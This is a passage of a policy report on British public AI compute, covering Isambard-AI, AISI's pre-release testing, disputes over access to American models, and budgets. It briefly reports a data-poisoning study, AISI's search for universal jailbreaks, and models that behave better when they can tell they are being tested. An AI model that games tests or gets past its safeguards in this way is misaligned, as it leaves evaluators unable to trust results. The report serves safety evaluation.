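OpenAI has never published the size of the run that produced GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP from the hardware and the duration, and grades the estimate as low-precision. At that size, Isambard-AI would need

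$$\frac{2 \times 10^{25}}{1.86 \times 10^{23}} \approx 107 \text{ days}.$$

Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Isambard-AI would need about 7.3 years to do that much computation, longer than the five to six years its designers expect it to stay in service. The estimate for the earlier Grok 3 is slightly smaller and more precise, and Isambard-AI would need 6.8 years to match it.

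These times assume that nobody else uses the machine and that no chip fails. If the job achieved only 30% of peak speed, they would rise to 143 days and 9.8 years. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve the original times, to 54 days and 3.7 years.

The 7.3-year figure probably understates the gap with the newest models. Epoch AI's published estimates do not cover the closed frontier models of 2026, so repeating the calculation would benefit from a newer figure. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would take Isambard-AI about 37 years, though it is not certain that any company has done one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies have been using a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods. It also notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly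 better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so companies have reasons not to simply train the biggest model they can.

The largest training run that the whole of Isambard-AI could complete in 90 days would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, a little less than GPT-4 took. Training methods have improved since 2023, so the model would probably be better than GPT-4. But the run would use 11.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 30 times the yearly plan in the earlier example, and would stop every other project on the machine.

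If the AIRR reached 420 AI exaFLOPS by the current measure, all in a single machine, a training run of Grok 4's size would take about 134 days. But the government plans to combine several supercomputers with rented cloud computing, and a training run could not easily use all of them at once.

### How fast each side is growing

Going from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS in five years means growing about 1.8 times a year. Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend to 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Their speed grew 2.5 times a year. Five more years at that rate would make the leading machines about 98 times as fast, so the ratio between them and the AIRR would grow by

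$$\frac{2.5^5}{20} \approx 4.9.$$

The choice of trend makes a large difference.

| Trend for the leaders | Growth per year | Growth in five years | Ratio to the AIRR grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading public machines, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 times | 25 times | 1.2 times |
| All leading machines, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 98 times | 4.9 times |
| Leading company machines, 2019 to 2025 | 2.7 times | 143 times | 7.2 times |
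| Largest single site since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 380 times | 19 times |

The last row uses Epoch AI's finding that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months. That trend rests on little more than two years of data and is the least safe to extend to 2030. The top row shows that the British target implies slightly slower growth than leading public machines elsewhere have achieved. This comparison is loose because the target is for a total across several machines, while the trends follow the largest single machines. If the AIRR spreads its new capacity over several sites, its biggest machine will grow less than twentyfold.

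The gap is expected to widen mainly because the companies' spending is growing faster than the government's. Isambard-AI's hardware and buildings cost over £200 million for 21 AI exaFLOPS, or about £9.5 million per exaFLOPS. The government plans to spend over £1 billion on roughly 400 more, or about £2.5 million each, so it is counting on prices falling to about a quarter. That is plausible given the data of Pilz and colleagues, in which speed grew 2.5 times a year and hardware cost 1.9 times. Each dollar therefore bought about 1.3 times as much speed every year, or nearly 4 times as much after five years. The government also plans to do more of its spending later, when chips should be cheaper. But the companies can buy the same cheaper chips. If the cost of their leading machines keeps growing 1.9 times a year, it will be 25 times as high after five years, while £1 billion is only five times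 what Isambard-AI cost, a difference large enough to account for the whole fivefold widening.

Electricity could slow the leaders down. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the leading machine of 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They expected power to be the main constraint and to push companies to divide training runs between sites. So far, power has not held the largest sites back. They projected about 600 megawatts for June 2026 and 1 gigawatt for June 2027, but New Carlisle had passed 1 gigawatt by November 2026. A limit on single sites also might not slow a company's total growth much.

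### What the TOP500 ranking measures

Isambard-AI ranked 11th on the TOP500 list in November 2025. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that a year later it had fallen to 15th, and the older Cambridge machine, Dawn, had fallen from 92nd to 117th. Isambard-AI itself had not changed, but faster machines had joined the list above it. The list changed little in the second half of that year. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) records only 27 new systems in the November 2026 edition, the fewest ever, and no change in the top ten since June.

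Many company clusters are missing from the list, so a loss of four places can look mild next to a gap of 37 or 320 to 1. To enter a cluster, a company would have to take it off paying work to run the test, and the company may not want competitors to know how many chips it has.

The TOP500 test is a poor guide to AI work because it times the solution of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku get similar scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no GPUs. The TOP500 is of some use for comparing Britain's public machines with other countries', but it provides very little information about OpenAI's computing power.

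### Who owns the machines and what academics can use

Pilz and colleagues estimate that governments and universities owned about 60% of the world's known AI supercomputing power in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Joint projects held the rest. The most powerful public machine they found, El Capitan at an American national laboratory, had 22% of the speed of xAI's Colossus.

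Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power, so a single large machine could change these percentages. The direction is much more reliable than the exact figures. Governments also disclose more about their machines than companies do, so companies' true share is probably higher. For example, the dataset includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's.

Academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell along with their share of the machines. Earlier research cited by Pilz and colleagues found that they produced about 65% of these models in 2012 and 10% in 2023. British researchers had particularly little computing power. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report that the country's largest GPU systems before Isambard-AI had only a few hundred older chips each, and that the new machine offered about 30 times the AI performance of everything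 available before it.

A university can rent chips from a cloud company instead of owning a machine, but renting more than a few thousand is usually too expensive for academics, even for a short time. Salmon describes a government-commissioned survey of British compute users by the consultancy Technopolis. Almost half of the respondents had access to local or private clusters. National facilities provided just under a third of the computing that academics used. Technopolis warns that its invitations probably reached too many people who already used national machines, so the true share may be lower.

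Technopolis' national totals need more caution. Technopolis estimates that Britain currently needs 33 billion to 40 billion GPU-hours a year, counted in H100s, and that national programmes meet about 15% of this. That would be about 5 billion to 6 billion GPU-hours. Isambard-AI, by far the largest machine in those programmes, can supply at most 48 million a year, about a hundredth of that. Either the total is much too high or the 15% is not a share of GPU-hours. The survey is more useful for showing where researchers get their computing than for estimating how much the country lacks.

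### Whether the largest training run is the right comparison

The roadmap assigns AISI's computing power to testing and risk analysis, and the institute does not build frontier models. Isambard-AI would need 7.3 years to reproduce Grok 4, but nobody has given the institute that job. On this view, AISI does not need as much computing power as the laboratories whose models it tests, so the largest training run is the wrong comparison.

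That objection is valid, but it does not show that the gap is small. Of the measures in the table at the start of this section, training runs show the smallest company lead, because even the companies use only part of their compute for them. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the biggest training runs required. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A safety institute also runs experiments, so the 160-fold lead in research and training compute is a better guide to how its research capacity compares with a company's than the 30-fold lead in training runs.

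For planning, it makes more sense to measure how long the institute's own jobs take on the machine it can use. One of the 10-billion-parameter training runs in the yearly plan would take an hour and a half on all of Isambard-AI, regardless of how many more chips OpenAI buys. Whether such jobs are enough for useful safety work is a separate question.

Some jobs do grow with the frontier, such as hosting the largest open-weight models, which needs more memory as those models get bigger. Comparing machines by FLOP per second can understate how quickly an older one falls behind at this. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6 times. The larger figure also accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a model can produce text. Isambard-AI may therefore be falling behind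 faster at hosting large models than its training times suggest.

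## Deciding which parts of the work can keep pace

OpenAI's 160-fold lead in research and training compute rules out some kinds of work for a state institute but hardly affects others. Keeping pace could mean building models as capable as the companies' own, testing new models before release, understanding how models work, or developing safeguards that companies adopt. Compute is the main obstacle only to the first.

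| Aim | Main obstacle | How well an institute can keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Building comparable models | Compute | It cannot, without spending on a company's scale |
| Testing models before release | The developer's permission, and the developer's own government | AISI did so for most of 2026, but lost access to some models in September |
| Understanding how models work | Access to the newest models' weights | A few months behind, using open-weight models |
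| Developing safeguards that companies adopt | Getting the companies to use them | Well at finding weaknesses; new methods are unproven |

### Building comparable models

AISI is not trying to build a frontier model, but a government could have a serious reason to want one, because a country that relies on another country's models can lose access to them suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned everyone except US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new Anthropic models. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models for all users a day later, and that the department lifted the ban less than three weeks after imposing it.

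A publicly trained model would remove that risk but would be a poor substitute. Isambard-AI's full capacity for 90 days would be enough for a training run slightly smaller than GPT-4's. The institute can already download open-weight models that were only four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests, and nobody can withdraw a model once the institute has a copy. Storing the best current ones would cost almost nothing, since each takes up only about a terabyte.

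The supply of newer open-weight models is less secure. Both models in AISI's comparison come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing their weights. If that happened, a government would have a stronger case for training its own, but it would still need to spend far more than Britain plans to.

### AISI's testing record in 2026

AISI published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement in April. Two days later, ministers used the results in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn business leaders that the model was substantially better at cyber attacks than earlier ones. Farrell (2026) writes in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that few governments have responded this fast to a new AI model.

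In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version completed the simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three. It was also the first model to complete an attack on a second simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A test result can therefore be out of date within a month even if the model's name has not changed.

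AISI also had access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release in June. A minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with that access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. This is a strong record for a body with no legal power to demand a model, and AISI achieved it mostly on other organisations' chips.

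Farrell attributes the speed partly to staffing. AISI can offer technical experts twice the usual civil service salary because it counts the cost as research and development, under capital spending. It also has a faster hiring approval process. Another government could copy both arrangements fairly cheaply, without a supercomputer.

It is harder to say whether the tests have kept pace in difficulty. Newer models succeed at nearly all of AISI's short cyber tasks, so the results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, and how much more it can do remains very uncertain. The standard limit of 2.5 million tokens also lowers scores, and raising it costs money. Building harder tasks takes time from people who know how to attack computer networks, and the institute cannot make up for a shortage of them with GPU-hours.

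### The dispute over access to American models

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw the exclusion as part of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

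ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter from Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". On his account, Anthropic had not singled out Britain, which would be some comfort diplomatically, but AISI still could not test the model. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release and was in daily contact with companies, including Anthropic.

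On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the request was meant to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model.

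The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe equals the time between the two newspaper reports. The actual interruption may have been longer, since the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks earlier.

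The White House asked for American agencies to get access first, which is less severe than a ban. But if they use all the time before a release, AISI gets the model at the same time as ordinary customers. It can then test the public version, but that version's safeguards may refuse the dangerous requests AISI most needs to try. Attackers may also already be using any weakness AISI finds at that stage.

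Farrell wants governments to have the power to enforce safety requirements, and recommends combining AISI's expertise with the European Union's regulatory powers. Such powers could stop a company from declining to take part, but they might not help if the company's own government forbids it to share a model. An American company facing a British legal duty and an American ban could comply with both only by keeping the model out of Britain.

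The British government has tried persuasion instead. In December, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them independent evaluation by AISI. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer might work with the United States, because American agencies get the models first but the American centre has only about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Joint testing would give Britain earlier access and the United States more testers.

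### Open-weight models and the lag behind the frontier

Open-weight models let researchers study a model's internal workings without a developer's permission, but at the cost of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in July. The importance of that delay depends on how fast models are improving. AISI measures progress by the length of cyber task, in human working time, that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Shah reports that by May 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If a model is $d$ months behind and the length doubles every $T$ months, the best closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

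$$2^{d/T}.$$

With the newer estimate, the best closed model could complete tasks 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model could if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. If the closed model could complete 14-hour tasks, the open-weight one would manage tasks of about 5 to 8 hours. With the older estimate, progress is slower, so the same lags would give a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

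The lag is also known only for cyber tasks, and could be longer or shorter for biology, deception or AI research. The estimate compares an open-weight model with closed models available to the public or selected partners, but companies may have stronger models internally. Resolution, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2026, expects some of the most advanced models to remain unavailable to most people for long periods after their development. An institute that studies only open-weight models would be further behind any stronger internal models than the estimated four to seven months.

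A few months' delay is tolerable for much of this research. An interpretability project often takes several months itself, and often studies features that most large language models share. The delay is much more serious for an institute trying to decide whether a particular new model is safe to release.

### When findings carry over to larger models

Fully understanding an open-weight model would be of limited use if the findings applied only to that model. Two models with the same cyber score may differ in their training text and later training, so they may work differently inside. Researchers at public institutions also run many experiments on models much smaller than the leading ones. They need to judge which findings will carry over to other models.

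In the study of malicious text by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the number of malicious documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model, even though 250 documents are only a tenth as large a share of ten times as much text. Testing only the smaller models would have given the right answer for the larger ones, although none of the models tested was as large as a frontier model.

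In AISI's cyber tests, a finding from older models did not carry over to newer ones. A limit of 2.5 million tokens is useful for comparing models, but the newest models gain the most from a higher limit. A tester who chose 2.5 million because older models gained little beyond it would therefore underestimate newer ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also did better than AISI's estimate of the trend predicted, even with its revised doubling time of 4.7 months. Shah reports that AISI could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

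A finding from a small model is more likely to carry over to a larger one when it doesn't depend on an ability the small model lacks. For example, a small model that cannot tell when it is being tested has no way to behave better during tests, so a detection method that works on it may fail on a model that can tell. Results measured at several model sizes are also safer to rely on than a result from one size, provided they follow a steady pattern.

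Testing at several model sizes is feasible only up to a point, because the computing time for a training run grows with the square of the model's size if the run uses 20 tokens of text per parameter.

| Parameters | GPU-hours for one training run |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 83 |
| 3 billion | 750 |
| 10 billion | 8,300 |
| 30 billion | 75,000 |

The three smaller runs take about 9,100 GPU-hours together. The largest would use nearly a fifth of the 400,000 GPU-hours in the hypothetical yearly plan, even without a comparison run. So an institute could check most findings on models of up to 10 billion parameters and test only the most important ones on larger models. For still larger ones, a developer would have to repeat the experiment on its own model.

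This problem remains open for safeguards. AISI's directors wrote to Burnham in November that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". The Straits Times reports that they also saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. More experiments on today's open-weight models can reduce that doubt but not settle it.

### Getting developers to adopt safeguards

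AISI helps to improve safeguards by trying to break them. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

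The DSIT release says that AISI works with companies to strengthen their safeguards. It does not show how much of the 40-fold improvement came from that work, and companies also have their own testers and commercial reasons to stop jailbreaks. It is still plausible that AISI contributed, because it needs little computing power to find a specific weakness in a closed model, and the developer can act on that finding immediately.

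Inventing a new way to make models safe is slower and much less certain to have an effect. AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports total funding of £27 million. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million.

The difficulty is turning a good research result into a change in how companies train their models. Resolution's founders, who include people from AISI's own alignment team, write that several non-profit organisations work on the theory of alignment but that none has yet affected how frontier models work. They also describe how Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and now Resolution's leader, helped to establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main alignment method in use today, which trains a model on people's judgements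 of its answers. He did that work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

This example suggests that an outside group needs close contact with companies and results that their engineers can reproduce, though one example cannot prove that new safeguards have to come from inside companies. A state institute would need only enough computing power to show convincing results on smaller models, because the developer could test the method on a frontier-sized one. The few thousand GPU-hours for a series of small training runs might be enough.

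### When AI agents do the research

Until recently, a laboratory with 100 times as many chips did not have 100 times as many researchers, which limited how much its extra computing power could speed up safety research. If AI agents can do useful research, each additional chip also adds some research labour. In their November letter, AISI's directors pointed to companies' growing use of AI to build their next models.

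This argument is central to the case for Resolution. The organisation plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant, which Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution's hiring goes and how much compute it needs.

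Resolution says the money should put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the frontier laboratories. Its founders argue that the companies are moving very fast and have more resources and quicker feedback from experiments. They also think that AI agents became good enough to run experiments in late 2025, and that models have since begun to make real progress in mathematics. Resolution wants to combine the two abilities so that its researchers can check an agent's theories and experiments against each other. It expects to have most of its impact if automation succeeds, which would take a very large number of tokens. Even before the grant, the founders were preparing to raise at least ten times their initial target of $100 million to $150 million if early work went well.

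The yearly plan gives an idea of how much labour is at stake. Suppose that the institute spent all 400,000 GPU-hours on research agents, using the trillion-parameter open-weight model from the hosting example. With long conversations, that model takes about 630 GPU-hours per billion tokens, so the plan would provide

$$\frac{400{,}000}{630} \approx 635 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

At one billion tokens per week-long task, the low end of what AISI found, 635 billion tokens would cover about 14 years of work for one researcher working 46 weeks a year. At five billion per task, they would cover less than three years. All of Isambard-AI could provide about 120 times as much labour, and OpenAI's research and training chips could provide about 160 times as much as Isambard-AI.

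These figures are optimistic because they assume that agents succeed every time they attempt a task that would take a person a week. AISI's largest estimate for reliable completion was 14 hours of human work, on cyber tasks. The token counts also come from cyber and software tasks, where it is usually clear whether the agent has succeeded. Alignment research often has no clear test of success. Resolution itself says that models lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that some of their mistakes will be very hard to catch. Its founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

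People therefore have to check the results, which limits the advantage of having more chips. If each week-long task takes half a day to check, one person would need about 320 days, a little more than a year's work, to check all 635. Checking the output of the whole of Isambard-AI would take about 165 people working full time, and checking the output of OpenAI's research and training chips would take more than 26,000. So a company with 160 times as many chips would have much less than 160 times as much usable research, unless it could also automate most of the checking.

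That is some reassurance for a public institute, though it may not last. Checking is easiest to automate in work where a program can confirm the answer, and companies will probably do more of that work first. The labour gap would then open quickly in programming and mathematics and more slowly in research that depends on judgement.

### Buying tokens or running agents on public chips

An institute that lacks research labour does not necessarily need more chips. The best AI agents run on closed models, so the institute would have to pay the developers for each token. It could run agents on a public supercomputer only by using an open-weight model, which would probably be less capable.

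The costs appear to be similar. AISI's longest cyber attempts cost less than $60 each, or at most about $1.20 per million tokens if they used the full limit of 50 million. At that price, 635 billion tokens would cost about $760,000. Isambard-AI's yearly cost works out at about £1.15 per GPU-hour if the machine is always busy, so 400,000 GPU-hours cost the public about £460,000 (about $610,000). Both estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the newest closed models may cost more. Even so, cost isn't a strong reason to use scarce public chips for this, since a similar amount of money would buy a better agent.

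Resolution's budget fits this view. It plans to buy tokens for its agents and to use GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". The GPUs would still matter, because agents can design experiments much faster than people. A researcher who used to run one fine-tuning experiment a week might want to run ten. Automation could therefore increase demand for the kind of job Isambard-AI can handle, even if the agents run elsewhere.

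Paying for tokens also leaves the institute dependent on the seller. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, any research group whose agents used them would have had to stop or switch models. AISI could reduce this risk by testing its agent software on an open-weight model in advance and arranging enough public computing time to run that model if it lost access to a commercial one. This would be a reasonable use of priority access, and it would cost little unless the backup was needed.

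Access to the most capable models may also depend on security. Resolution expects developers to demand strong security before sharing these models with outsiders, and gives this as a reason to create one large organisation that can spread the cost. Its main office will be in Berkeley, California. This location might help if the US government again favours American organisations, although the June ban also applied to foreign staff at American companies.

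The grant is large for a non-profit, but it will not bring Resolution close to the companies in computing power. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $137 million a day. At that rate the whole $160 million, which also has to pay for salaries, would last about 28 hours. Resolution will have to make up for the difference by choosing research the companies neglect.

### Where to put public effort

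The British government is the clearest advocate of large public compute and plans to expand the AIRR. In the June debate recorded by Hansard, a minister defended the government's approach to AI security partly by citing £1.6 billion of investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, including £1.1 billion for AI hardware. The case for this spending is that Britain needs abilities that do not depend on foreign companies or governments. A critic could reply that in September Britain had one of the best-equipped safety institutes in the world and still could not get Mythos 5.1. More hardware would have let AISI do more with open-weight models, which are useful but are not the ones it had asked to test.

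Farrell puts staff and legal powers first. He recommends that the European Commission copy AISI's arrangements for pay and hiring, and offer permanent contracts instead of ones that must be renewed every year and end after six. AISI's testing record supports this well, since most of the testing needed skilled people and the companies' permission. The best reply is that staff can leave and companies can withdraw permission. Resolution has recruited AISI's chief scientist and several of its alignment researchers, with pay well above what academics and non-profits usually offer. A supercomputer stays where it is, and research on open-weight models can continue during a dispute over access. But new staff need time to learn to use the machine well, so it can't fully make up for losing experienced ones.

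A third option is to leave the work to the companies. Resolution's founders considered joining one, and they fairly describe the advantages as access to models, existing security and knowledge of how the models were trained. They accept that people with close access to frontier models are best placed to solve some problems. Among governments, President Trump's comes closest to this position. He has rejected worldwide AI regulation, calling it a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Yet his administration wanted to test new models itself before allies received them, so it was unwilling to rely entirely on the companies' own checks.

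Resolution's founders say they are staying outside the AI companies because they believe safety research there has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them based on experiments rather than theory. They also want to be free to say so publicly if they find that alignment is much harder than expected. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also accepts that no single organisation can ensure that very advanced AI is safe. OpenAI backed that statement with $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, though at 2026 prices this would pay for only about 80 minutes of its own computing.

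## Choosing where the computing power comes from

The hypothetical plan's 400,000 GPU-hours would cost $1 million, or about £750,000, assuming a recent Nvidia chip rents for $2.50 an hour. That is just over 1% of AISI's yearly budget, so an institute with modest plans could afford to rent everything. Its choice of source depends less on price than on how soon it can get the chips, whether enough of them are linked, who can see its data and what happens if a supplier pulls out. Cost matters more for a larger programme, since renting the equivalent of a tenth of Isambard-AI for a year would cost about £9 million, or 15% of AISI's budget.

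### AISI's budget and the new money of autumn 2026

DSIT (2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough "to maintain current operations". If inflation is 2% a year, the last payment will be worth about £57 million in 2026/27 prices. DSIT did not give a separate figure for compute.

On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later (Professional Security, *Budget comments*). HM Treasury's announcement specified that new money for another body, the AI Economics Institute, would last three years, but it gave no period for AISI's money and earmarked none of it for compute.

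The extra £120 million would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over three years, or to £180 million for one year if paid all at once. A single payment suits buying chips or paying rent in advance, but permanent staff need continuing funding. If AISI spent all the extra money on a machine with Isambard-AI's lifetime cost per chip, it could buy and run about 2,200 chips but would have none of it left to hire people to use them.

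Other parts of the same Budget could reduce the gain. Healey cut departments' capital budgets by a further 1% from 2027/28 to 2029/30, on top of an earlier 1% cut. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, estimates that this will cost BIST, the department that replaced DSIT, around £1 billion over four years. AISI counts even its salaries as capital spending, so it has no obvious protection. If the 2% cut were spread evenly, AISI would lose £1.2 million a year from its £60 million, more than it would cost to rent all the computing power in the hypothetical plan. However, the department is still working out where the cuts will fall, and ministers could spare AISI.

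The timing of compute bills adds a smaller risk, because DSIT reserved the right to move money away from programmes that underspend. If an institute budgets to test a large open-weight model in March and the developer delays the release until May, the institute appears to have underspent in one financial year and has to find the money again in the next. It could avoid this by agreeing in advance to carry the money over, or by buying chip time that it can use in either year.

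The industry whose products AISI tests supported its increase. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, had asked for it before the Budget and called it "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes*. *Budget Bytes* puts the Budget's spending on AI security at over £415 million, so AISI received less than a third. Some of the rest went to new bodies that may compete with AISI for staff, such as a £40 million unit to investigate incidents of AI agents going out of control.

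### Renting chips

Cloud companies rent chips by the hour. A customer can usually pay less by committing to months or years, or by accepting that the company may take the chips back at short notice. Interruptible chips work well for a large batch of independent test questions, because the institute can repeat the few that are interrupted. They are a poor choice for a long agent test, which has to run without a break.

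Renting is probably the fastest way to get 64 chips for a new open-weight model, if the institute has already signed a contract and approved the provider's security. If it has to start a public procurement on the day a developer announces a model, the developer may publish the weights before the institute can choose a provider.

A training run needs hundreds of linked chips, which are harder to rent for a short time. The plan's ten runs use 512 chips for two weeks, which costs about $430,000. If the provider insisted on a three-month minimum, the bill would rise to $2.8 million, and the chips would be idle for most of that time unless the institute found other work for them.

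Leaving a provider can also be slow and expensive. An interpretability team might have a petabyte of internal values saved from models, which would take more than nine days to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. If the provider charged five cents per gigabyte for data leaving its network, the copy would cost $50,000. An institute that wants to be able to switch quickly should keep its essential data elsewhere from the start.

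### Owning chips

Isambard-AI costs about £1.15 per GPU-hour, or $1.53, if it is always busy. An owner pays most of that whether or not anyone uses the chips, so the share of the time they must be busy before owning becomes cheaper than renting is

$$\frac{\text{cost of owning per hour}}{\text{rental price per hour}} = \frac{1.53}{2.50} \approx 61\%.$$

A small cluster would have to be even busier, because it lacks Isambard-AI's economies of scale. The plan's steady work would keep 20 chips busy almost all the time, but the extra chips needed for peak demand would mostly be idle.

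Even the 61% figure makes ownership look better than it is, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Pilz and colleagues' data show that a dollar spent on hardware bought about 1.3 times as much speed each year as the year before. If rental prices followed that trend, renting the amount of computation one of today's chips does in an hour would cost $2.50 in the first year and about $0.88 in the fifth. The average over five years would be $1.58, almost the same as the hourly cost of owning a chip that is never idle. But rental prices may not follow the trend, since a shortage can push them up, and an owner is protected from that.

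Control is a stronger reason than cost to own chips. An institute with its own machine can start a test at any hour, disconnect the machine from the internet, and keep working if a supplier withdraws. But it needs staff to run the machine, and buying a large one takes time. Isambard-AI opened almost two years after the government announced it in September 2023, whereas a few servers in an existing data centre might take months.

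### Using a national supercomputer

Time on a public machine costs the institute nothing, and Isambard-AI has the fast network that large training runs need, but many others want to use it. The government's Sovereign AI programme received over 200 applications from start-ups in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The start-ups asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours, about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Applicants often ask for more than they need when the time is free, so this is a poor measure of real demand. The government nevertheless responded by doubling the computing power available to the start-ups it backs.

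An institute could get onto such a machine within hours or wait weeks, depending on the priority rule. It also has to plan for the machine's retirement, which for Isambard-AI should come in 2030 or 2031. A promise of access to Isambard-AI would then be useless unless ministers had extended it to the replacement.

### Borrowing a partner country's machine

A partner country could lend computing time in return for staff or test results. The two governments would first have to agree on who can log in, whose secrecy rules apply and who may publish the results, which could take months. The US ban in June on foreigners using Anthropic's models, and the White House's request in September, suggest that such an agreement might not survive a political dispute. Once a model's weights are public, sharing the work may be easier. AISI and its American counterpart could each run half of the tests on their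 own chips and exchange the results, so neither would need an account on the other's machine.

### Nvidia's donated compute

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia promised Britain computing power worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider British safety and security research community. The rest will support work with Imperial College London and two new university-led laboratories, BOLD at Oxford and SOFAIR at University College London.

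Nvidia does not name AISI as a recipient. In its report on the pledge, CNA mentions AISI only as background on Britain's role in AI safety. AISI might qualify as part of the wider research community, but it cannot safely count on the donation yet.

The amount of computing depends on the price. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the pledge would provide

$$\frac{50{,}000{,}000}{2.50} = 20 \text{ million GPU-hours a year},$$

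or about 2,280 chips in constant use. Nvidia gives only a dollar value, so the hourly price is an assumption.

| Price per GPU-hour | GPU-hours a year | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 33 million | 3,800 |
| $2.50 | 20 million | 2,280 |
| $4.00 | 12.5 million | 1,430 |

At the middle price, the donation equals about 42% of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity and 50 times the hypothetical plan. It could provide more computing in later years if computing gets cheaper and the donation's dollar value stays fixed, or less if the parties value the chips at a high list price. Britain's negotiators should ask for a minimum number of GPU-hours on a named type of chip.

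Nvidia will pay British cloud companies in its partner programme to supply the computing from data centres in the UK. It has not yet agreed which companies to use, the technical design or the commercial terms. Researchers who need 500 linked chips could therefore get only small groups of separate ones, even if the total computing supplied each year is large.

Part of the donation will go to laboratories that also develop AI. In the government announcement *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, says it will create a new generation of open-source models, and BOLD's Jakob Foerster describes a search for fundamentally new ways to build AI. Nvidia says all the donated computing is for agent safety and security. Developing AI and making it safe overlap, since a new design might be safer, but someone will have to decide which projects count as safety research.

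### Credits and hosted access from developers

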